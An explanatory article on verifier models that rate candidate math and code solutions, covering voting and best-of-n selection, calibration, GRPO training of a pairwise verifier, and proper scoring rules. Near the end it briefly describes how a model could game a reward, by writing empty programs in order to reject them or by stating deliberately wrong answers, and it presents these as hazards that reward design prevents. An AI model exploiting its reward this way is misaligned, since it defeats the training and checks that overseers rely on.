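# Explanatory verifiers: models that score candidate solutions with calibrated confidence and written reasons

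## Choosing among several answers when there is no answer key

An explanatory verifier is a language model that reads proposed solutions to a problem, writes out reasons for judging them right or wrong, and gives each one a graded confidence that it is correct. Such a model is needed because language models generate text partly at random, so they can reach different answers when they attempt the same problem again. On hard problems, a later attempt is often right where the first was wrong, and the user must choose among them. Programmers can run tests on code, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof, but an ordinary mathematics question with a numerical answer comes with no such check.

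The generator is the model that produces the attempts. Each attempt, including its final answer, is a candidate. A verifier is a model that judges whether a candidate is correct without access to the reference answer.

### One problem, eight answers

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a school math problem. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The bundle costs $16, so his new total is $26 and he saves $34. One model-written solution misses the word "each", prices the bundle at $8 and gives $42 as the savings.

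Suppose a generator attempts this problem eight times, with the invented results below. The answer 42 comes from the mistake just described, and 30 comes from forgetting the discount.

| Candidate | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | no | 0.30 |
| 2 | 34 | yes | 0.85 |
| 3 | 42 | no | 0.20 |
| 4 | 30 | no | 0.10 |
| 5 | 42 | no | 0.35 |
| 6 | 34 | yes | 0.70 |
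| 7 | 42 | no | 0.25 |
| 8 | 34 | yes | 0.60 |

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, ignores the verifier's scores and returns the most frequent final answer, which here is 42, by four votes to three. Best-of-n samples n candidates and returns the one with the highest verifier score. Here that is candidate 2, which has the right answer, 34. An oracle is an imaginary verifier that has the answer key. It would also return 34, even if only one of the eight candidates had reached it.

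The oracle's success rate is called coverage, or pass@n. It is the probability that at least one of n candidates is correct, and no method that only picks among the candidates can beat it. If c out of N sampled candidates are correct, a random draw of k of them includes a correct one with probability 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For Tim's problem, this probability is 38% for one candidate, 64% for two, 82% for three, and 100% for six or more, since only five candidates are wrong.

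Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, can far exceed the accuracy of selection. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the largest accuracy gain from majority voting or any off-the-shelf scoring model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Correct answers to the newly covered problems were increasingly rare among the samples, and both methods usually failed to select them.

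Best-of-n has its own weakness because it relies on a single top score. If candidate 5's score changes from 0.35 to 0.999, best-of-8 returns 42. Such an error is realistic, since one of the verifiers tested by Zhang and colleagues gave 0.999 to the real solution ending in 42. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) provides a formula for best-of-k accuracy averaged over every possible draw of k candidates from a larger pool. Applied to the altered table, it gives 38% for one candidate, 54% for two, 55% for three, 49% for four and zero for all eight. Sampling more candidates helps at first but then hurts, because a larger draw is more likely to include candidate 5. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in practice, with accuracy improving up to about 400 candidates per problem and then declining.

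A compromise is weighted voting, which adds up the scores behind each answer. In the altered table, 34 totals 2.15 and 42 about 1.75, so the right answer still wins despite one badly wrong score. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the options on AIME 2025, an American competition exam, with 32 candidates per problem. A single attempt was right 51.9% of the time, best-of-32 60.8%, plain majority voting 66.6% and weighted voting 68.8%. The verifier was small, but the result is a reason not to assume that picking a trained verifier's top-scored candidate beats counting votes.

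The verifier in that experiment was discriminative, meaning that it reads a candidate in one pass and outputs only a number. A generative verifier writes an assessment before giving its verdict. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their discriminative verifier scored the faulty solution to Tim's problem at 0.999. Their generative one wrote out the price of the bundle, found the discrepancy and scored the same solution at 0.0015. They chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it does not show how often the two kinds differ.

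### Calibration and discrimination

Scores can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. They are calibrated if stated confidence matches observed frequency, so that 80% of the candidates rated 80% likely to be correct are correct. Discrimination is how well the scores separate correct candidates from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

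Suppose a verifier gives every candidate 50% on a set of problems where half of all candidates are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half of the candidates it rates at 50% are right. Its expected calibration error, the standard measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is zero. But eight identical scores don't help anyone choose among Tim's eight candidates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy always has zero calibration error, whatever that accuracy is.

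Conversely, a verifier that gives 0.02 to every correct candidate and 0.01 to every wrong one is useless as a source of probabilities, but best-of-n selection with it would pick a correct candidate whenever one exists, as an oracle would.

A verifier's confidence can be calibrated and vary across questions, yet still not help it choose among answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. These scores are calibrated, but all the answers to any one question get the same score. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with two questions and ten responses to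 each. Nine responses to the first question are correct and all ten score 1, while only one response to the second is correct and all ten score 0. The AUROC is 0.9 when the twenty responses are pooled, but 0.5 within each question.

Two studies found in real data that confidence scores can do well by other measures and still be poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues tested scores computed from a model's own word-by-word probabilities, on five reasoning models and three benchmarks. For every model, every score was better at predicting which questions the model would tend to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to one question. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, the scores were close to chance at separating answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four ways of getting a confidence out of a model and used each to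 weight a vote. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error, 0.005 after a standard correction, but needed only 10% fewer samples than ordinary voting to reach the same accuracy. Using the probability behind that 0 or 1 gave a calibration error of 0.030 but needed 46% fewer samples. The reduction in samples tracked how often the correct answer in a right-wrong pair from the same question had the higher score, which was 52.2% for the first method and 62.3% for the second. Because the study compared only four methods, and the worst-calibrated one ranked in the middle, the results show only that calibration was a poor guide to the reduction in samples, not that it did harm.

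### What choosing needs and what stopping needs

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores within one problem, so halving every score in the table would still leave candidate 2 on top. Weighted voting adds the scores of identical answers, so their sizes matter too. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four identical wrong answers score 1 each and one right answer scores 2. The right answer ranks first, but the wrong answer wins the vote 4 to 2.

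Other decisions compare a score with a fixed threshold. A system might accept a candidate rated above 0.8, generate more candidates if none reaches that level, and decline to answer if the budget runs out. Halving every score would then matter, because no candidate could pass. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, call this requirement comparability across questions, meaning that one threshold must mean the same thing on every problem. They show that the probability of a whole response can fail this requirement because it shrinks with every added word, so a low value may only mean that the answer is long. In their tests on a small chat model, the correlation between a score of this kind and correctness was 0.49 over all questions but 0.15 on those where fewer than half the candidates were right. When the model was asked to judge its own answers, the correlation fell somewhat less,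 from about 0.47 to 0.22, but that is still weak on the questions where declining to answer matters most.

Some of these decisions need less than full calibration. Withholding the least confident tenth of all answers depends only on how the answers are ranked, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) observes, although here the ranking must hold across questions. Calibration adds an estimate of how accurate the remaining answers are. A rule that stops sampling at the maximum score needs only that score to be reliable. In *RubricRefine* (2026), a study of agents that use software tools, candidates that the verifier scored 0.6 were right 60% of the time, while those it scored 0.8 were never right. Picking the highest score from that middle range can do worse than picking at random, but a rule that stops only at a perfect score can still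 work.

Even a well-calibrated model can also lose many correct answers when it withholds doubtful ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates such a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, a typical level for factual questions. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut its errors to 5% also discarded 52% of the correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. The exact percentages depend on the simulated spread of scores, but the problem is general. If a right answer and a wrong one both have a calibrated confidence of 70%, the score gives no way to keep the first and drop the second.

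*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses one model to select among 32 candidates and, in a separate experiment, to stop sampling once a confidence condition is met. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the model cut selection errors from 24.7% under majority voting to 3.1%. These rates cover only problems with at least one right and one wrong candidate, so they exclude problems where every candidate is wrong and the verifier should reject them all.

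### From trained verifiers to written verdicts

The modern line of work starts with Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI in 2021. They used GPT-3 models and GSM8K, a new set of grade-school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. At test time, the second model ranked 100 new candidate solutions to each problem. With this ranking, a generator of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one of 175 billion answering alone, a gain they compared to a thirtyfold increase in model size. They acknowledged that their marking wrongly accepts solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning.

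The next year, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed an alternative that needed no training in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Their method samples many answers and picks the most common one. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The share of samples that agreed also tracked accuracy, so voting gave a rough measure of confidence with no extra work. Voting can fail on problems like Tim's, where a tempting misreading can get more votes than the correct answer.

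In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier to write a step-by-step check before its "Yes" or "No", and averaged the score over 32 separately sampled checks. When a 9-billion-parameter verifier chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. That gain combines the benefit of having many candidates with the benefit of judging them well.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), from the AI chip maker Cerebras, built on these ideas by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as a verifier. Before training, the model gave nearly every candidate a 10 out of 10, although only about half were correct, so it was close to the constant verifier described earlier but was not calibrated. The trained verifier reads a problem and two candidates together, writes a rationale, and then rates each candidate from 0 (high confidence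 that it is wrong) to 10 (high confidence that it is right). Since each candidate has its own rating, both can be low.

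## How the pairwise verifier is trained

Qwen3-8B gives almost every solution full marks, a tendency that Cerebras (2025) says is common among current reasoning models. Garg and colleagues set out to remove this bias. The model writes its own judgments during training, so it needs no human-written ones to copy. A program compares the model's ratings with the answer key, and training reinforces the judgments whose ratings came closest.

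### From two solutions to two ratings

The verifier's input is a question and two responses, A and B. Qwen3-8B generates both responses, each consisting of hidden reasoning between special tags followed by a clean solution for the reader. Garg and colleagues delete the hidden reasoning, then drop any example whose input is still longer than 6,144 tokens (words or pieces of words). Both steps save space, which is scarce because each input contains two solutions. However, deleting the reasoning also removes any doubts that appear there but not in the solution, so the verifier can't use them.

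The verifier generates ordinary text, with the reasoning inside its own pair of tags and the two ratings at the end. For Tim's cable problem, it might give 2 to the solution ending in $42 and 9 to the one ending in $34.

The reward depends only on the ratings, not on the written reasons. Training therefore favors whatever reasoning tends to produce good ratings, whether or not it is a sound explanation.

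### The training data

Garg and colleagues started from a public collection of 110,000 math and 14,000 coding problems, released with the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). They used the math problems that came from NuminaMath, a large set that is full of errors because text-recognition software extracted it from PDF files. The Skywork team had already removed proofs and other open-ended questions, near-duplicates, and questions that a mid-sized model solved either every time or never. The team had also used two larger models to judge the quality of each question, 16 times each, and kept only questions with at least ten favorable judgments.

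Garg and colleagues filtered the questions further because a wrong label would train the verifier to reject good solutions. They removed questions with several parts or several answers, and questions that a strong language model flagged as ambiguous. They also removed multiple-choice questions, because the answer key sometimes gave the text of an option when the question asked for its letter, or the reverse. They kept only questions whose answer evaluates to a single number. When the standard checking software failed to parse an equation, it returned "False", the same result as for a wrong answer. The team adjusted the software and removed the examples that still produced errors.

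The coding problems came from the competition site Codeforces and the practice site LeetCode. They were easier to check, since a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

The math data consists of 3,634 pairs of responses from 628 questions, about six per question. Garg and colleagues don't give a matching count for code. As in OpenAI's 2021 work, the math labels depend only on the final number, so a badly reasoned solution can count as correct.

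They held out 294 of the pairs to test the verifier, but they do not say whether these pairs come from questions that were left out of training. If not, the verifier could do well from memory. Suppose the training data includes several pairs of solutions to Tim's problem. The verifier is rewarded for rating solutions ending in 34 highly and those ending in 42 poorly. If a held-out pair also concerns Tim's problem, the verifier can rate it correctly by recalling that 34 is the answer, without checking the arithmetic. One of the two solutions might even have appeared in a different pair during training. There are about six pairs per question, so if the held-out pairs were chosen at random, almost all of them would share a question with a training pair. Splitting the data by question would prevent this overlap.

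### How GRPO works

The training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and its reasoning models made well known. The model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used GRPO to raise one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam from 15.6% to 77.9%, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting.

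For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the model and computes a reward for each. It then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how the output compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens more likely if their output had a positive advantage and less likely if it had a negative one.

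Suppose the prompt contains Tim's problem, a wrong response A and a right response B, and the verifier writes four judgments. The ratings below are invented, but the rewards follow Garg and colleagues' formula, where rewards closer to zero are better.

| Judgment | Rating of A (wrong) | Rating of B (right) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | −0.50 | +1.31 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | −1.39 | +0.35 |
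| 3 | 9 | 9 | −1.91 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | −3.06 | −1.45 |

Training would strongly reinforce the first judgment and discourage the last. It would also slightly reinforce the noncommittal second judgment, because that judgment did better than the group as a whole.

An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by using the group average instead, but Nathan Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that it is often run with far more samples per prompt, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. Garg and colleagues sampled 16 judgments per pair in the first stage. They also used a small penalty (coefficient 0.001) for drifting from the original model.

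The model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is then zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when outputs are graded only as right or wrong and k of G are right, the strength of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight outputs, this expression equals 0.5 when four are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. On a large set of math problems with known success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards throughout.

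Ratings from 0 to 10 should reduce this waste, since two judgments with the same verdict can still earn different rewards, but the untrained Qwen3-8B hardly used the scale. If a model gives both responses a 10 in 97% of its judgments, all 16 judgments in a group will give those ratings 61% of the time. Garg and colleagues discarded groups in which every judgment earned the same reward.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that dividing by it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard problems, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this step. The choice may matter little in short runs on small models. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared four variants on a one-billion-parameter model, and their average accuracies after 80 steps ranged only from 49.7% to 53.7%.

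### Two stages, and what went wrong in the second

The first stage used only math. The second added code, and Garg and colleagues changed several settings after running into trouble.

| Setting | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Math | Code and a subset of the math |
| Training steps | 240 | 120 |
| Maximum sequence length | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Batch size | 256 | 512 |
| Entropy coefficient | None | 0.001 |
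| Hardest problems | Included | Removed |

The verifier's training run is short compared with that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger model that Guo and colleagues trained for 10,400 steps. How often the verifier saw each math pair depends on whether its batch size of 256 counts outputs or pairs. Guo and colleagues count outputs, so their batch of 512 means 32 questions with 16 outputs each. By that convention, the verifier's batch covers 16 pairs, and the 240 steps of stage 1 are little more than one pass through the math data. If the 256 counts pairs, the verifier went through the data about 18 times, which would make memorized answers a more serious worry for the held-out test.

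In stage 2, Garg and colleagues observed truncated responses, entropy collapse, and ratings concentrated around 5. They suggest that the problems were difficult for the model to handle within its token budget.

If the maximum length covers input and output together, as it usually does, the original limit of 8,192 tokens would explain the truncation. An input of 6,144 tokens would leave only 2,048 for the verifier's reasoning and ratings, and a judgment cut off before its final line contains no ratings. Doubling the limit to 16,384 would leave at least 10,240 tokens for the judgment.

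Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula, −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because the tokens it makes more likely appear more often in later samples, where it can reinforce them again. When entropy collapses, the outputs in a group become nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

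Some decline in entropy is healthy, since a model that has learned something should be more certain. *Long-MDR* (2026), a study of research agents, diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that runs with low entropy throughout performed worse, while a difference in entropy confined to the last few steps hardly affected performance. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* also reports that premature collapse is generally associated with worse performance.

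Garg and colleagues' remedy was an entropy bonus, a small addition to the training objective that favors more varied output. *PAEC* (2026) points out that raising entropy uniformly can shift probability to unlikely tokens that make no sense in context, and proposes raising it only at the points in a solution where a decision matters. Entropy can also rise too far. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30 and then exploded in the next two versions. *Long-MDR* still uses the bonus. It returns to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resumes with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate, on the grounds that a stronger bonus earlier in training can disrupt learning.

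The reward may explain the ratings near 5. When about half the responses are correct, a verifier that cannot tell right from wrong loses the least reward on average by rating each response 5. This is why the judgment that gave two 5s in the example above earned a positive advantage. The natural remedies are to give the verifier more room to work and to remove problems it is unlikely to judge correctly, and Garg and colleagues did both. They filtered out problems with a difficulty above 0.8, estimated from how often sampled solutions succeeded. This filtering gives the verifier less practice on the hardest problems, where a pair is most likely to contain two wrong answers.

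They also doubled the batch size, which presumably made each update less noisy. They report no runs that test the four changes separately, so their results don't show which change fixed which problem, or whether all four were necessary.

### What the training changed

Garg and colleagues tracked the verifier's accuracy on the held-out math pairs in four groups: neither response correct, only the first correct, only the second correct, and both correct. Separate results help reveal crude strategies, which can do well on some groups. A verifier that rates everything highly does well when both responses are correct and fails when neither is. One that always prefers the first response does well when only the first is correct and badly when only the second is.

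The untrained model followed the first of these strategies. Accuracy improved in all four groups during training, so the verifier did not simply replace its bias toward high ratings with a bias toward low ones. The graph covers about 250 steps, which suggests that it describes only stage 1. The doubt about shared questions also applies to this result.

In another comparison, the trained and untrained models rated Qwen3-8B's solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The trained verifier showed a much larger and less variable gap between its ratings of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, both on problems Qwen3-8B usually solved and on those it usually failed. This comparison does not depend on how the pairs were split, so it is better evidence that the verifier learned to judge solutions, although it comes from a single exam.

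Training a model to criticize solutions could have made it worse at solving problems. To check, Garg and colleagues had the verifier attempt each problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams 15 times. Its average accuracy was 0.78 on AIME 2024 and 0.68 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.77 and 0.66 for the original Qwen3-8B. They call the results statistically similar but add that the training possibly even enhances reasoning. The differences are weak evidence of that, because each year's exams have only 30 problems, or 450 attempts, and chance alone would often produce a difference of one or two percentage points even if all the attempts were independent.

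The skill's survival is less surprising given the results in *VeriThinker*. Chen et al. (2025) trained a different model of similar size to verify solutions, aiming to make its reasoning more economical. Its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8% on AIME 2025 and from 94.0% to 94.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems. Its solutions also became much shorter, with the average length on MATH500 falling from 3,790 tokens to 2,125.

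## Making the rating a calibrated probability

The answer key marks each response right or wrong, but doesn't directly show how confident the verifier should have been. Garg and colleagues get graded confidence from these marks by using a reward that is highest on average when the rating reflects the true chance that the response is correct. However, the ratings are not themselves probabilities, and a standard step in GRPO can undo the incentive.

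### The rating that earns the most

The reward formula first maps a rating v, from 0 to 10, onto a number p between 0.1 and 0.9:

p = 0.1 + 0.08v

The reward for each rating is log p if the response is correct and log(1 − p) if it is wrong, and the reward for the whole judgment is the sum over the two responses. A rating of 10 gets −0.11 on a correct response and −2.30 on a wrong one, while a 5 gets −0.69 either way.

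Suppose a response has probability q of being correct. Any particular solution is simply right or wrong, so q describes the verifier's limited view: of all the responses that look equally convincing to it, a share q are correct. The expected reward is then

q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is (q − p) / (p(1 − p)), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected reward peaks at p = q. A scoring rule like this one, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability, is called proper.

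Setting p equal to q and solving for v gives the best rating, (q − 0.1) / 0.08, cut off at 0 and 10.

| True chance of being correct | Best rating | Chance implied by v/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 50% |
| 80% | 8.75 | 87.5% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 100% |

Dividing the rating by ten gives an exaggerated probability, by as much as 10 percentage points near the ends of the scale. Putting the rating back through the formula corrects this, so that an 8 means 74%. This does not work for a 10, which means only "90% or more".

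Garg and colleagues narrowed the range to keep the logarithm from becoming extremely large or infinite. With p = v/10, a single rating of 10 on a wrong response would earn a reward of minus infinity. The drawback is that a response with a 91% chance of being correct should get the same rating as one with a 99.9% chance, so best-of-n has to break ties among its most promising candidates by some other means.

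Because the two rewards are added together, the verifier does best by rating each response on its own merits. Two different answers to Tim's cable problem cannot both be right, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The best ratings therefore add up to at most 10, which is easy to test. A verifier that gave 8 to the solution ending in $34 and 7 to the one ending in $42 would be overconfident about at least one of them.

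### Is squared error worse?

Garg and colleagues write that they chose a logarithmic reward because squared error often pushes predictions to the extremes, but they give no experiment or citation for this. Squared error is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that a response is correct, and y is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Its average over many predictions is called the Brier score. If the response is correct with probability q, the expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest at p = q. Squared error is therefore proper too, and its incentive does not favor extremes. For example, if q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and 0.30 for stating 1.

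A weaker version of their reason does hold up, because squared error penalizes overconfidence less, relative to hedging, than the logarithmic reward does. If a response has an 80% chance of being correct, the expected penalty under squared error exceeds that of the best rating by 0.01 for a 10 (p = 0.9) and by 0.09 for a noncommittal 5 (p = 0.5), nine times as much. Under the logarithmic reward, the extra penalties are 0.044 and 0.193, a ratio of only about four. However, the narrowed range removes the part of the logarithmic curve that penalizes overconfidence most.

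Squared error has the practical advantage that it never exceeds 1, so the probabilities don't need to be restricted to a narrower range. With p = v/10, a solution with a true 80% chance of being correct would get an 8.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers with either logarithmic loss or squared error to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Neither loss was consistently better. For classifiers trained on question-answering data, expected calibration error on that data was 0.07 with logarithmic loss and 0.09 with squared error. On other datasets, it was 0.24 with logarithmic loss and 0.33 with squared error. For classifiers trained on math, both losses gave an error of 0.10 on math, but squared error did better on other datasets, at 0.27 against 0.33. These classifiers were trained with supervised learning, and reinforcement learning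 adds a further complication.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper reward

A proper reward encourages honest ratings only if training favors the outputs with the highest expected reward. GRPO can fail to favor them because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a response has a 70% chance of being correct, and the verifier rates it 5 (p = 0.5) half the time and 10 (p = 0.9) the other half.

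| | Response is correct (70%) | Response is wrong (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without division | +0.29 | −0.80 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of 0.9 with division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

On raw expected reward, a rating of 0.5 is better than 0.9 by about 0.07, because the higher rating's large loss on wrong responses outweighs its smaller but more frequent gain on correct ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so only their frequencies matter. The 0.9 then gets a positive average advantage, and training reinforces it. In any group with just two distinct ratings, the higher one gets a positive average advantage whenever q is above one half. Switching to squared error would not help, because it too favors the higher rating on correct responses and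 the lower one on wrong responses.

The Cerebras reward covers two responses at once, which weakens the effect. If each response independently has a 70% chance of being correct and both ratings vary as in the table, the average advantage of a 0.9 rating in a large group falls from +0.4 to about +0.16, but still has the wrong sign.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified this problem and showed why it reinforces itself. The division does little harm while a model's predictions are spread evenly over the whole range. Once they gather on one side of 50%, rewards vary more when the less likely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalty for being confidently wrong. The predictions then move further from 50%, which shrinks the penalty again.

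The first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each category with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model had to learn these rates by choosing among 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99. With the division, it chose 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half and 0.99 for every category with a rate above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when only the division was removed. The second test used results from real experiments to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

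Accuracy hardly changed in either experiment, because predictions of 70% and 99% are both above 50% and so count as the same answer. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the damage. Discrimination did get worse, with AUROC falling from 0.82 to 0.75 on the artificial data and from 0.72 to 0.69 on the gene data.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They showed that in large groups the division has the same effect as replacing the true probabilities with different ones. For a response that is either right or wrong, the replacement for q is

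(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the response is correct and σ₀ is the standard deviation when it is wrong. In the example above these are 0.29 and 0.80, so GRPO trains the verifier as if the 70% response had an 86% chance of being correct. Ye and colleagues point out that the distortion need not always be overconfidence. Depending on the spreads, it can also flatten the predictions or shift probability from one outcome to another.

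Their experiment used a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched news articles and forecast real events. With a logarithmic reward, its Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 2 is worst. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. With a squared-error reward, the scores were 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, but part of that gap comes from unusable outputs, which received the worst score. There were 121 of these with the division and 3 without it. In both comparisons, there was no significant difference in how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct.

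Both studies concern outcomes that are random or still in the future, whereas the correctness of a math solution is fixed. The argument still applies when a verifier cannot fully tell right solutions from wrong ones, because the solutions it cannot tell apart are a mix of right and wrong.

Garg and colleagues do not say whether they kept the division. We can't infer it from their training library, VeRL, because Bereket and Leskovec used the same library for both versions of the gene experiment. The trained verifier's ratings are spread across the scale rather than piled up at the two ends, which suggests either that Garg and colleagues removed the division or that it did less damage in their setting. Training the verifier with and without the division, and changing nothing else, would show which explanation is right.

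### Two rewards with different aims

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write programs and to rate pairs of its own solutions. They removed the division by the standard deviation, but their reward undermines calibration in another way. Each rating is converted to a score s between 0 and 1 and compared with the true label y, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A score within 0.2 of y earns 1 − |s − y|, and any other score earns nothing. The verifier's reward is the average over the two solutions.

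Under this rule, when a solution has an 80% chance of being correct, the verifier earns 0.64 on average for an honest score of 0.8 and 0.80 for a score of 1. When the chance is 51%, it earns nothing for an honest score and 0.51 for a score of 1. The best policy is to give 1 to every solution that is more likely right than wrong and 0 to every other. A verifier that fully learned this policy would give the same score to a solution that is barely more likely right than wrong and one that is almost certainly right.

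Singh and colleagues added the 0.2 limit because, without it, the verifier learned to give every solution a score of about 0.5. Removing the limit would not restore calibration, because the expected value of 1 − |s − y| is qs + (1 − q)(1 − s), a straight line in s. The best score is therefore 0 or 1 unless q is exactly one half. A constant 0.5 avoids large losses, but it does not maximize the expected reward of a verifier that can judge solutions at all. A proper scoring rule also favors middling scores from a verifier that can't tell right from wrong, but it rewards more informative scores as soon as the verifier can.

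They also trained the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The same model writes and rates the solutions, so without this restriction it could earn verification rewards by writing empty programs and rejecting them. But the restriction means that at least half of the solutions in the verifier's training are correct, so the probabilities it learns would tend to be too high on hard problems, where most solutions are wrong. Both choices make the ratings a poor basis for a fixed threshold, though neither is necessarily a serious problem for V1, which uses its ratings to rank solutions to the same problem.

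Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability q of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states q, and it then equals q − q(1 − q), or q². Because q² rises with q, the reward also favors the answer most likely to be correct.

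With a logarithmic penalty, this scheme would favor deliberately wrong answers whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being correct. At 50%, for example, an honest answer would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0. The Cerebras verifier can safely use a logarithmic penalty because it has no control over the solutions it rates.

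Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR and compared it with the same model trained only to give correct answers. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the paragraphs removed, RLCR cut calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. On math, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed.

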